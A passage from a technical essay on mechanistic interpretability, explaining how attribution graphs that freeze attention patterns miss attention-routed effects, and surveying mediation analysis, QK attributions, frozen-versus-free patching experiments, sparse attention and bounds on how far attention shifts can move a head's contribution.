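A rerun measures the size of an effect but does not explain it. A researcher can delete an error node and see the logit fall by 1, but still not know what the node represented. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) warns that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow starts at error nodes. Attention patterns can also go unexplained. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds attribution graphs for an image generator and treats the attention weights as constants, calling the task of tracing them back to features "a separate, harder problem". Its graphs also leave out dozens of later blocks, so a feature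 that matters only after its signal has passed through them appears to have no effect. For language models, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) had already developed a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features.

The replacement model may also use different mechanisms from the real one. Even with unlimited access to the real network, we can't always tell which description of it is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They enumerated its sub-networks and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly by themselves.

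The researchers also tested two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. The other checks for "A but not B" or "B but not A". For each algorithm, they searched for groups of neurons that respond to interventions exactly as its intermediate steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so they could not tell which algorithm the network uses even though they could inspect and change everything in it.

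Many people who read an interpretability result cannot rerun the model. The circuit-tracer library lets anyone build and test graphs for open models of up to 14 billion parameters. But Ameisen and colleagues also built graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights Anthropic has not released, so outsiders can't recompute the attention patterns for those graphs. Published interventions may not supply the missing information either. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tests its circuits by deleting or amplifying features while attention stays frozen, and readers can't work out the total effects from those results.

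### Direct and indirect effects

In statistical terms, a frozen attention pattern is an omitted mediator. It lies between the feature and the output, whereas a confounder influences both from outside. Causal mediation analysis has precise definitions for this situation.

Let Y(a, m) be the logit when the feature is in state a (1 for present, 0 for removed) and the attention patterns are m. Let M(a) be the patterns that the network computes by itself when the feature is in state a. Removing the feature lowers the logit by

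Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Natural direct effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1))

Natural indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

Measuring the direct effect means removing the feature but keeping the original patterns. Measuring the indirect effect means keeping the feature but pasting in the patterns from the run without it. "Natural" means the mediator takes a value it would have had in a real run.

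*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied these definitions to gender bias in language models, with neurons and attention heads as mediators. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) used them to study how models match verbs to subjects. To measure an indirect effect, the researchers kept the prompt unchanged, set one neuron to the value it would have had if the subject were switched between singular and plural, and measured how much the model's preference between verb forms changed.

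Whether an effect is called indirect or total depends on what counts as the cause. Mueller and colleagues call the result of patching a component its indirect effect, because the component carries information from the prompt to the output. If the component itself is the cause under study, the same number is its total effect.

The frozen-attention effect is the natural direct effect with the attention patterns as the mediator, because the experiment removes the feature and keeps M(1). "Direct" here means that the effect does not pass through changes in the attention patterns. It can still pass through many later features and through the content that heads copy. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues use the word more narrowly. They describe an edge weight in a graph as the direct effect of one feature on another, given the attention pattern, so it also excludes routes through other features.

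Suppose removing a feature lowers a logit by 0.4 with attention frozen and by 2.0 with attention recomputed. The attention-routed effect is 1.6, four times the effect in the graph. A hypothetical head would produce these numbers if it read from one relevant position and added its attention weight times the value of the content there to the logit. Removing the feature would lower the weight from 0.8 to 0.4 and the value from 4.5 to 4.0.

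| | Original attention (0.8) | Attention without the feature (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Original content (4.5) | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Content without the feature (4.0) | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The total effect is the logit's fall from 3.6 to 1.6, which can be divided in two ways. If the content changes first, the logit falls by 0.4, then by another 1.6 when attention changes. If attention changes first, the logit falls by 1.8, then by another 0.2 when the content changes. The natural direct and indirect effects are the first step in each order, 0.4 and 1.8, so they add up to 2.2 instead of 2.0. The extra 0.2 is the change in weight times the change in value (0.4 × 0.5), and it arises because the two changes interact.

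*Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) calls this a potential shortcoming of the method for neural networks, since only linear models guarantee that the two natural effects add up. The attention-routed effect avoids the problem because it is defined by subtraction. It is also the number a reader of an attribution graph needs, since the graph already gives the 0.4. However, this subtraction counts all of the interaction as attention, so a statement such as "80% of the effect runs through attention" should state the order of the subtraction. In the opposite order, the figure here would be 90%.

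Researchers also need to report what else they held fixed, because two experiments described as "ablating" a feature can measure different quantities. For example, the circuit-tracer library offers three kinds of intervention. One of them, constrained patching, prevents knock-on effects on MLP outputs within a chosen range of layers.

### Matching the tool to the gap

Someone needs a sensitivity parameter only if they have the 0.4 but not the 2.0, and the right kind of parameter depends on why the rest is missing.

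| What is missing | Example | Suitable tools |
|---|---|---|
| A confounder: a hidden cause of both the exposure and the outcome | A probe, or a property of the input that nobody assigned | E-value, Rosenbaum's Γ, omitted-variable formula |
| A mediator: a route that the method holds fixed | Frozen attention patterns | Direct and indirect effects, measured by a rerun or bounded |
| An approximation error: a mismatch between the copy and the original | Reconstruction error of a transcoder | Bounds based on the size (norm) of the error, worst-case bounds |

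Tools for dealing with confounding are suited to correlational evidence, such as the predictions of a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from a model's activations. If a probe on one layer predicts whether the model will refuse a request, the activations there may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode some other concept that influences both. No one has intervened on the model, so the situation resembles the one Cornfield faced with smoking.

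The definitions from mediation analysis apply directly to frozen parts, but the sensitivity parameter ρ mostly does not. Imai and colleagues needed ρ because experimenters could not assign the students' attitudes. A researcher can paste any attention pattern into an open network, which removes the hidden common causes that ρ describes. The parameter would matter in a study that only recorded attention weights across many prompts and correlated them with the output.

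Approximation errors have no exposure and no hidden cause. The researcher knows the error vector exactly on the original prompt, but not how it would change after an intervention or on another prompt. In those cases, a limit on the error's size is more useful than a limit on its correlation with something else.

Cinelli and Hazlett's omitted-variable formula can't be applied to an attribution graph, although an edge weight looks like a regression coefficient. A regression coefficient is estimated by comparing many cases, and an omitted variable biases it by varying along with the exposure across those cases. The formula describes this bias with two shares of variance. Because an edge weight is computed from the model's parameters and a single prompt, there is no variance across cases, so neither share exists and a robustness value can't be calculated.

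What does transfer is the general form. In a simple regression, the bias is the slope linking the omitted variable to the exposure times the omitted variable's effect on the outcome. The term that frozen attention sets to zero has the same form, with one product for each attention weight αⱼ. Followed through to the logit, it is

Σⱼ (∂αⱼ/∂a) · (∂logit/∂αⱼ)

The first factor is how strongly the feature's activation a affects the weight, and the second is how strongly the weight affects the logit. As with a confounder, an excluded mechanism matters only if both factors are large, but here anyone with the model's weights can compute them instead of guessing. This is an illustrative analogy, not a published method.

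Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that most methods that score input features, such as the words of a prompt, compute associations relative to a chosen reference and measure causal effects only under extra assumptions. The choice of reference also matters inside a network. An edge weight counts a feature's whole activation, so it implicitly compares the feature with zero. In the earlier example, the "accountant" feature had activation 5 and weight 0.4, which gave an edge of 5 × 0.4 = 2. Compared with a typical activation of 4, it would add only (5 − 4) × 0.4 = 0.4.

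### E-values for the cues in a prompt

No published study appears to apply any of these statistical tools to an attribution graph. The nearest example concerns model inputs. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The models often contradicted their own estimates of the two lengths, and the researchers suspected that three superficial cues were responsible: which name comes first, which is more popular (judged by page views), and which is more closely associated with words such as "longest".

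These cues are often right, which makes them hard to separate from knowledge. The more popular country has the larger population in 68% of the pairs, though the more popular chemical element has the higher atomic number in only 24%. Lehmann and colleagues therefore selected a subset of questions in which each cue favoured the correct answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues and of whether the model's own estimates ranked the pair correctly. For each cue, they divided the model's accuracy when the cue favoured the right answer by its accuracy when it did not.

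For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the risk ratio for order was almost 2 and the E-value was 3.28. For popularity and word association, the E-values were roughly 1.1 to 1.6. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that unmeasured variables could more easily explain the effects of these weaker cues.

The E-value for order adds little, though, because the researchers controlled the order. They asked about every pair in both orders, so anything else that is true of the Danube and the Nile is the same in both versions. In a follow-up, they took prompts where the cues and the model's own estimates agreed, and swapped only the names. Small and mid-sized models often switched their answers to follow the new order, which is much stronger evidence of an order effect than a high E-value.

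Nobody can assign popularity in the same way. A famous river probably also has more text about its length in the training data, and its name may be more familiar in other ways. By Ding and VanderWeele's bounding factor, a hidden property associated with both popularity and the outcome at a risk ratio of 1.5 could produce a risk ratio as high as 1.125. The measured ratios for popularity were about 1.1 to 1.25, so a fairly weak confounder could account for the smaller ones. The E-value is informative for this cue, and it indicates that the result is fragile.

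### When a claim goes further than its evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability research should use the vocabulary of causal inference to prevent such mismatches. They ask researchers to begin with an estimand, the precise quantity that would answer their question, and then to identify the hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, which they call an equivalence class. If the estimand differs between those hypotheses, the evidence does not determine its value.

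Attribution graphs fit this description well, though this application is an illustration, not a published result. For the claim "feature A causes answer B", the obvious estimand is the total effect of A. The graph gives A's effect with attention frozen. The equivalence class contains every network that would give the same graph on this prompt, including networks whose attention would change in very different ways if A were removed. The total effect is zero in some of these networks. A sensitivity parameter limits how much attention can change, which narrows the class. A worst-case bound is the range of total effects across the whole class.

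Joshi and colleagues also sort evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The lowest rung is association, such as a probe's accuracy. The second is intervention, which includes ablation and patching. The third is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened on this particular prompt if an activation had been different. They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A network can run the same prompt again with the activation changed, but they add that a counterfactual claim also requires a model of what is held fixed. For example, the run where the logit falls by 0.4 and the run where it falls by 2.0 are both easy to do, but neither is "the" counterfactual until someone specifies what happens to attention.

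They also warn that an intervention can show that a component is enough to change a behaviour without showing that the behaviour depends on it. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues asked Gemma-2 (2B), an open model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They suppressed the features for Texas, multiplying their activations by −4, and amplified the features for California tenfold. The model's top answer changed from Austin, with a probability of 44%, to Sacramento, with 30%. The experiment shows that those features can switch the answer, but it does not rule out other routes by which the model reaches "Austin".

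Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to find out how common such mismatches are. They placed each paper's method and the wording of each claim on the ladder. "Correlates with" counts as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of claims, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%. The rate was nearly the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the mismatches.

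These figures are rough. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the main labels under human oversight, and seven models then repeated the task. Their agreement about the wording of claims was below the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Joshi and colleagues give 47% to 54% as the robust range, depending on how one treats conventional phrases, but when Opus 4.5 relabelled the same claims with a fixed prompt, it found gaps in only 41.9%. The paper also treats "encodes" inconsistently: its labelling rules put the word on the highest rung, while its checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures how readers could interpret the wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

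The ladder also does not capture the problem of excluded mechanisms. Removing a feature with attention frozen is an intervention, and "A causally affects B" is a claim about an intervention, so the pilot study's method would record no gap between the evidence and the claim. The estimand distinguishes the two if it specifies whether the attention patterns keep their original values or respond to the change.

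## How much of a model's behaviour runs through attention patterns?

The share of a model's behaviour that runs through attention patterns varies widely with the prompt and the intervention. For some prompts, a researcher mainly wants to explain why the model attends where it does, and an attribution graph leaves that out. In a large set of measurements from November 2026, freezing attention removed about 10% of the effect of one kind of intervention and 39% of the effect of another.

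### Two prompts that the graphs fail to explain

Ameisen and colleagues describe two prompts of this kind in detail. The first is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the graph, features on the first "Sally" token have direct edges to the "Sally" logit. These edges show that the model copied the name from earlier in the text, but not why it copied from that position.

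Researchers already understood this step in much smaller models. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Here the current token is "Aunt", so the head attends to "Sally", which followed the earlier "Aunt". The QK part of the head determines where it attends, so the graph omits this step. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards here, because older methods recovered the mechanism.

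The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B. The graph traces the answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)" and to the token "B", but it does not show the important step of how the model found that 1945 was correct.

Ameisen and colleagues then investigated by hand and found three features that seem to be active on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features are crucial. They conjectured that the model copies the letter B onto the tokens of "1945", marks those tokens as correct, and attends to them from the end of the prompt. Alternatively, they suggested, the model might give "B" and "1945" a shared tag and use it to attend directly back to "B". A graph with frozen attention can't show which explanation is right.

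A feature that acts only by moving attention gets no credit in the graph, even if it decides the answer.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a partial repair. It starts from the score that a head computes for each position before the softmax turns scores into weights. In a standard attention layer, the score is

score = xᵀ W y

where x is the residual stream at the position that reads (the query side), y is the residual stream at the position it might read from (the key side), and W is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in x if y stays fixed, and linear in y if x stays fixed.

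A sparse autoencoder can approximate each residual stream vector as a sum of a few feature vectors, each multiplied by its activation, plus a bias and an error. If the query-side features have activations aᵢ and vectors uᵢ, and the key-side features have activations bⱼ and vectors vⱼ, multiplying out gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms that involve a bias or an error

Kamath and colleagues call the terms of this sum QK attributions. They add up exactly to the score, and a researcher can sort them by size and read the largest ones.

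With invented numbers, suppose a query-side feature for "the current word is *Aunt*" has activation 2, a key-side feature for "the previous word was *Aunt*" has activation 3, and uᵀWv is 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score, which multiplies the position's weight by e³, or about 20, before the softmax divides by the total. If either feature is absent, the term is zero. The contribution must therefore be attributed to the pair, which an ordinary graph can't do because each of its edges has a single source.

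The number of feature pairs is a practical problem. With a hundred active features on each side, one head has 10,000 products for a single pair of positions.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

QK attributions explain one head at a time, so a researcher also needs to know which heads carry a given edge. This is hard to tell from a graph built with transcoders, because an edge between distant layers adds up the routes through every possible chain of heads. If each layer has 12 heads and the signal can also bypass them, ten layers allow 13¹⁰ routes, or about 140 billion.

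Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. The part of an edge that runs through attention is then

Σₕ aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ Oₕ Vₕ vₛ) · αₕ

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target features, vₛ and vₜ are their vectors, OₕVₕ is the OV part of head h, and αₕ is the weight with which the head reads the source's position from the target's. Each term in the sum is a *head loading*, the contribution of one head to the edge. A researcher can pick the heads with the largest loadings and examine their QK attributions.

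Attributions through MLP layers are linear in a transcoder graph but not after this change, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues also tried two alternatives: a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers, and sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention layers. In both, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

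### Explaining and testing the failed cases

For "Aunt Sally", a small set of heads carries the edges into the "Sally" logit. Their QK attributions suggest two heuristics, attending to any name and attending to the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only when calculating the attention scores of the heads with high loadings (roughly 3–10% of all heads). This left the content available for copying unchanged. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

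When the researchers froze the attention of the heads they were not steering, they could steer fewer than half as many heads and get the same effect. They suspect that later heads compensate for the steering when their attention is not frozen.

The "Sally" token picks up information about aunts in an earlier step. Its "first name" features on the query side interact with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side, and the heads copy the title's information to it. With longer names, several interactions can add up. When the prompt is about "Aunt Mary Sue" and breaks off after the second "Aunt Mary", "Mary" features interact with features for "the token after *Mary*", and the aunt-or-uncle features interact with each other. The cross terms between these two groups are weak, so two separate interactions together make the head attend to "Sue".

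In the antonym case, the model completes a French prompt meaning "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" (big). The original graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but it did not show what reversed the meaning. Ameisen and colleagues had guessed that "opposite heads" were responsible. Kamath and colleagues found that a limited group of heads carries these edges, and that "opposite" features on the query side help direct them. Inhibiting those features made the model much less likely to answer "large", and it began to predict synonyms of "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

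On the multiple-choice question, the important heads attend to tokens with "correct answer" features. Part of this attention comes from a constant bias on the query side, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, but they do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this mechanism by removing the "correct answer" features from option B and adding them to option A or C, and report that the results support it.

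A yes-or-no question gives especially clear evidence that a list of features can fail to explain a model's answer. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In the graphs for both prompts, the features that lead to the answer receive strong inputs from fairly generic features on the "banana" token. These inputs differ somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explains the different answers. The attention heads that carry them also differ, with one group attending to "banana" when the stated colour is correct and another when it is incorrect.

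Kamath and colleagues then changed the query side of these heads on the yellow prompt, adding a "red" feature and subtracting a "yellow" one. Attention shifted from the first group of heads to the second, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one in the prompt.

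### What remains unexplained

A large QK attribution doesn't always mean a large change in attention, because the softmax depends on the differences between positions' scores. If a pair of features adds 3 to the score at every position, the attention weights don't change. A head may also attend to "Sally" because something lowered the scores at other positions. Kamath and colleagues compute the scores at all positions, including the negative contributions, but they still have to search by hand for the ones that matter.

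Kamath and colleagues also left positional effects for future work. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which make W depend on the positions of the two tokens, so the residual stream does not contain everything that determines the attention score. This could matter for induction, because when a text mentions several people with titles, the head that links a name to its title should read from the nearest title.

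Their solution for chains of heads is also partial. It splits a chain into single-layer steps instead of identifying the important chains in a transcoder graph, which they think might require a search algorithm. Error nodes also leave some explanations incomplete. On the World War II question, the "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens, so the explanation ends there.

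The interventions on attention scores show that attention matters on these prompts. They don't show how much a feature acts through attention scores compared with other routes, because they alter only those scores.

### The same intervention with attention frozen and free

A researcher can measure how much of an intervention's effect runs through attention patterns by running the intervention twice, once with the patterns free to change and once with them frozen. The difference between the two results is the attention-routed effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports this comparison at 18,221 sites in six models with between 124 million and 1 billion parameters. The paper studies activation patching, not attribution graphs, but a reader of an attribution graph needs the same comparison.

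The experiments use pairs of prompts that call for different answers. One prompt is "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and its partner replaces "sweet" with "vile" and "cherished" with "hated". The output measured is the log odds of "terrible" over "great". Switching the whole prompt changes these log odds by an amount T, which serves as the unit. A site is one part of the sentence at one layer.

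At each site, they patched one run's activations into the other in two ways. Whole-state patching copies the entire residual stream vector. The second method copies only the vector's component along one direction, which distributed alignment search (DAS) trains to make the model give the other prompt's answer.

At the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, copying the whole vector moved the answer by 0.09 T, while copying only the learned direction moved it by 0.86 T. With attention frozen, the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09 T, so the other 0.77 T, or 89% of the total, was routed through attention.

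Tanyel and Ayvaz give a formula for how copying part of a vector from one run to another can have a larger effect through attention than copying the whole vector. Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' vectors, and let a be the gradient of a head's score with respect to the vector. To first order, copying the whole vector changes the score by a·Δ. Copying only the component along a unit direction d changes it by (a·d)(d·Δ).

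In an invented two-dimensional example, Δ = (3, 0) and a = (0, 4). Copying the whole vector changes the score by 0, since the score doesn't depend on the coordinate that differs. Copying only the component along the learned direction d = (1, 1)/√2 changes the score by (4/√2) × (3/√2) = 6. If the other scores stay the same, this raises an attention weight of 0.01 to about 0.8. Copying along d moves the vector along the second coordinate, which switching the prompts never does.

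Added up over all the sites, the two interventions depend on attention to very different degrees:

| Effect | Share that freezing attention removes |
|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | 10% |
| Learned direction | 39% |
| The learned direction's excess over whole-state patching | 58% |
| Learned direction, at sites where whole-state patching has no significant positive effect | 75% |

Most of the excess routed through attention comes from the final position, where the model produces its answer. Freezing attention at that position alone removed 43% of the excess, while freezing all attention removed 58%.

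The paper covers fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, but most of its results for the larger ones concern the last layer's output at the final position. No attention layer follows that point, so freezing attention can't change anything there. Tanyel and Ayvaz also took measurements inside the network for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on three tasks. Against a slightly stricter reference, 61–71% of the learned direction's excess ran through attention in these models, close to the 57–72% they found in the small models on the same tasks. They consider three tasks too few for a statistical test.

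The 10% figure is somewhat reassuring for graphs with frozen attention, because it suggests that most of the effect of replacing one prompt with a similar one passes through the content that heads copy. However, many of these prompt pairs differ by only a word or two, so their attention patterns may already be similar. The figure is also a ratio of sums, which can hide sites where freezing attention has a large effect.

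Neither percentage applies directly to the feature interventions that researchers use to test graphs. Like DAS, these interventions usually move an activation along a chosen direction, but the direction is not trained to maximise the effect, and researchers may amplify it far beyond its usual size. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn against applying their numbers to steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They cite 2026 work by Cheng and colleagues in which freezing all attention scores reduced the performance of refusal steering by only 8.83%.

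### Testing frozen graphs with free attention

Some researchers build their graphs with attention patterns frozen but let the patterns change when they test the graphs. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group a graph's features by concept and then try to swap one concept for another. For example, they suppress the features for Indiana and its capital in Gemma-2 (2B), amplify those for Minnesota and its capital, and check whether the model now names Saint Paul.

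The swaps succeeded in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of US states, compared with 0.7% for random sets of features with the same size and spread over layers. Both figures count the best result over several combinations of concepts and strengths, so they are higher than a single fixed test would give. The success rate was only 18.9% when the task was to name a painter from a painting.

Birardi and Paulo list the "attention-circuit blindspot" among their limitations and think it plausibly explains some of the failures. This is reasonable but untested, and other explanations are possible. Some capitals, including those of Nevada and Maine, rarely worked as targets, probably because the model gave them a low probability to begin with. Rerunning the failed swaps with attention frozen would help distinguish these explanations. If a swap works with frozen attention but fails with free attention, the change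 in attention causes the failure.

The successful swaps let attention patterns change, so they are better evidence about the real model than tests with frozen attention patterns would be. But they don't show how much of the effect ran through attention, because an intervention can succeed partly by changing attention patterns in ways the graph did not predict.

*DifFRACT* studies an image generator in which text features can influence image features only through attention layers that the two streams share. On the first of four image-generation steps, sources in the text stream account for 89.9% of the attribution in the graphs for image features, and by the last step they account for 5.4%. The prompt's influence is therefore greatest in the early graphs, and all of it reaches the image through attention patterns that the graphs hold fixed.

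Interventions confirm the timing. Suppressing the text features for a cat during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it. Attention patterns could change in response to the suppression, so the 72.2% is a total effect, and how much of it came from changes in attention is unknown.

### Making attention easier to trace

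Pairs of learned features are not the only way to take a score apart. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes ACC++, a method that traces what causes one head to attend from one token to another. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts. Applied to the score formula above, this gives

score = Σₖ σₖ (x·pₖ)(y·rₖ)

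where each pₖ is a direction on the query side, rₖ is its partner on the key side, and σₖ is the strength of the pair. ACC++ treats each direction as a possible signal and looks for the token embeddings, attention heads and MLP layers upstream that supply it. The only setting to choose is an attention threshold.

This sum is much shorter than the list of feature pairs. It has at most one term per dimension of the head's query and key vectors, or 64 in the smallest GPT-2, whereas a hundred features on each side give 10,000 products. But the directions come from the head's weights and may not match the features in an attribution graph, so a researcher who wants to use both together still has to work out how they relate.

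A more drastic option is to retrain the model so that each head reads from far fewer positions, as Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) do in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They give every possible link between two positions a gate that multiplies the usual attention weight by 1 (open) or 0 (closed). Training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a target.

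In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the links stayed open. The target loss was 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model. In OLMo-7B, a larger open model, 0.44% stayed open, and the target loss was 2.29, compared with 2.25 for the original.

Draye and colleagues then built attribution graphs for both versions of GPT-2. They measured how much of each edge ran through each head by blocking all routes through that head and recording how much the edge changed. They did the same for single key–query pairs, meaning one head's link between two positions. On ten pruned graphs, the sparse model took on average 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an edge. Computing these attributions took minutes per graph instead of hours, because closed links contribute exactly zero.

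One example from Draye and colleagues, "The opposite of 'large' is", is close to the French antonym prompt. Its graph has edges from features for "large" to the logit for "small". Five heads carry 80% of this connection in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. Draye and colleagues say their findings agree with those of Kamath and colleagues, but the "opposite" features in the sparse GPT-2 act mainly on the key side, while the intervention on "opposite" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku worked on the query side. The two models may recognise a request for an antonym in different ways.

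Sparse attention makes it easier to find the heads responsible for an edge, but the edge weights are still calculated with frozen attention patterns. To explain the patterns, the researcher must also trace what influences each query and key. The explanation is also of the retrained model, not the original. Retraining changed the weights to concentrate attention, so we cannot infer from the five heads which of the forty were essential before retraining.

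### From chosen prompts to other prompts

Measuring how much of an intervention's effect passes through attention patterns answers the question only for that intervention on that prompt. The published examples are a poor guide to how common large effects are, because researchers chose them for other reasons. Ameisen and colleagues concentrated on case studies in which attention was not central, and they report that they also found many prompts where it was. Kamath and colleagues later studied some of the prompts that had failed. The first selection understates the problem of freezing attention and the second overstates it, so neither shows how often it matters in ordinary use.

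Tanyel and Ayvaz cover a much wider range, with 78 tasks, but many of those use fixed sentence templates, and all the models are base models that have not been trained to follow instructions. The results also depend on the task. In tasks where a verb has to agree with its subject, freezing attention removed a median of 16–26% of the learned direction's effect, depending on the model. The median was 57–72% for words like "any", which need a negative word such as "no" earlier in the sentence, and for sentences in which a question word stands in for a missing phrase. A researcher who generalised from agreement to the rest of grammar would understate the role of attention by a factor of about three.

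Results can even differ depending on which way the same swap is made. For the movie review, the learned direction at the verb increased attention to the verb when the information came from the negative review. When Tanyel and Ayvaz swapped the reviews' roles, the same direction reduced that attention and moved the answer by only 0.03 T, so the average of 0.86 T represents neither case.

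## How far could a change in attention move the result?

A researcher can calculate how far a change in attention could move the result without rerunning the model with its attention free to change, given a limit on how much the attention scores can shift. For one head, the calculation gives an exact range of possible contributions. Across many layers, the range becomes too wide to be informative unless the researcher assumes a limit for every head.

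### A bound for one head

The derivation below is an illustration, but Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) solved the optimisation problem behind it in *Vertex-Softmax*. Their aim was to verify image classifiers, which means proving that no small change to an image can alter the predicted class.

Suppose that a head reads from position j with attention weight pⱼ. Let vⱼ be what the content there would add to the target (a logit, say) if the head read only from that position. The head's contribution is

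c = Σⱼ pⱼ vⱼ

Now let every score move up or down by at most ε (epsilon) before the softmax. Since the softmax exponentiates the scores, this multiplies each weight by a factor rⱼ between exp(−ε) and exp(ε) and then divides by the new total:

c′ = Σⱼ pⱼ rⱼ vⱼ / Σⱼ pⱼ rⱼ

c′ is a weighted average of the vⱼ. Giving one position more weight pulls the average towards that position's vⱼ but never past it. The direction in which changing a factor increases c′ therefore stays the same however far that factor has already moved, so c′ is largest when every factor is at one end of its range. Positions with vⱼ above some cut-off get exp(ε) and the rest get exp(−ε). With K positions sorted by vⱼ, there are only K + 1 splits to try. For the smallest c′, the two groups swap factors.

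Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi let each score have its own interval. They also prove that no valid method can give a tighter bound than theirs using only the intervals and the values vⱼ. Tightening it requires more information, such as which scores move together.

Only differences between the shifts matter, so ε can be half the gap between the highest and the lowest shift. For example, if one score falls by 3 and the others don't change, ε is 1.5.

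### A worked example

If a head attends to three positions with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the values at those positions are 2, 0 and −1, it contributes 1.4 + 0 − 0.1 = 1.3.

With ε = 0.5, the factors run from 0.607 to 1.649. The smallest contribution comes from lowering the weight of the first position and raising the other two:

(0.7 × 0.607 × 2 − 0.1 × 1.649) / (0.7 × 0.607 + 0.3 × 1.649) ≈ 0.74

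Doing the opposite gives the largest, 1.68.

The conclusion that this head raises the logit fails when the smallest contribution reaches zero. That happens when 1.4 exp(−ε) = 0.1 exp(ε), so exp(2ε) = 14 and ε = ½ ln 14 ≈ 1.32. At this value of ε, the weights are 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, so the head has moved most of its attention away from the first position.

There is also a quick approximation. The derivative of c with respect to score j is pⱼ(vⱼ − c), so to first order the contribution lies within

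c ± ε Σⱼ pⱼ |vⱼ − c|

The sum here is 0.49 + 0.26 + 0.23 = 0.98, which gives 1.3 ± 0.49 for ε = 0.5.

| ε | Exact range | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.20 to 1.39 | 1.20 to 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 to 1.68 | 0.81 to 1.79 |
| 1 | 0.23 to 1.87 | 0.32 to 2.28 |
| 1.32 | 0.00 to 1.93 | 0.01 to 2.59 |
| 2 | −0.64 to 1.98 | −0.66 to 3.26 |

The estimate is accurate for small shifts, but it is not a bound. At ε = 0.5 the true minimum is below its lower end, and from ε = 1 its upper end exceeds 2, the most that any position can supply. Its tipping point is almost right here, but only by coincidence. For a head with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 1 and −1, it puts the tipping point at 2.22, twice the correct value of 1.10. When attention is concentrated on one position, small shifts in the scores have little effect, so the first-order estimate overstates the head's stability.

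As ε grows, the exact range approaches the head's worst-case bound, which runs from the lowest value, −1, to the highest, 2. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that also allows the values to be uncertain.

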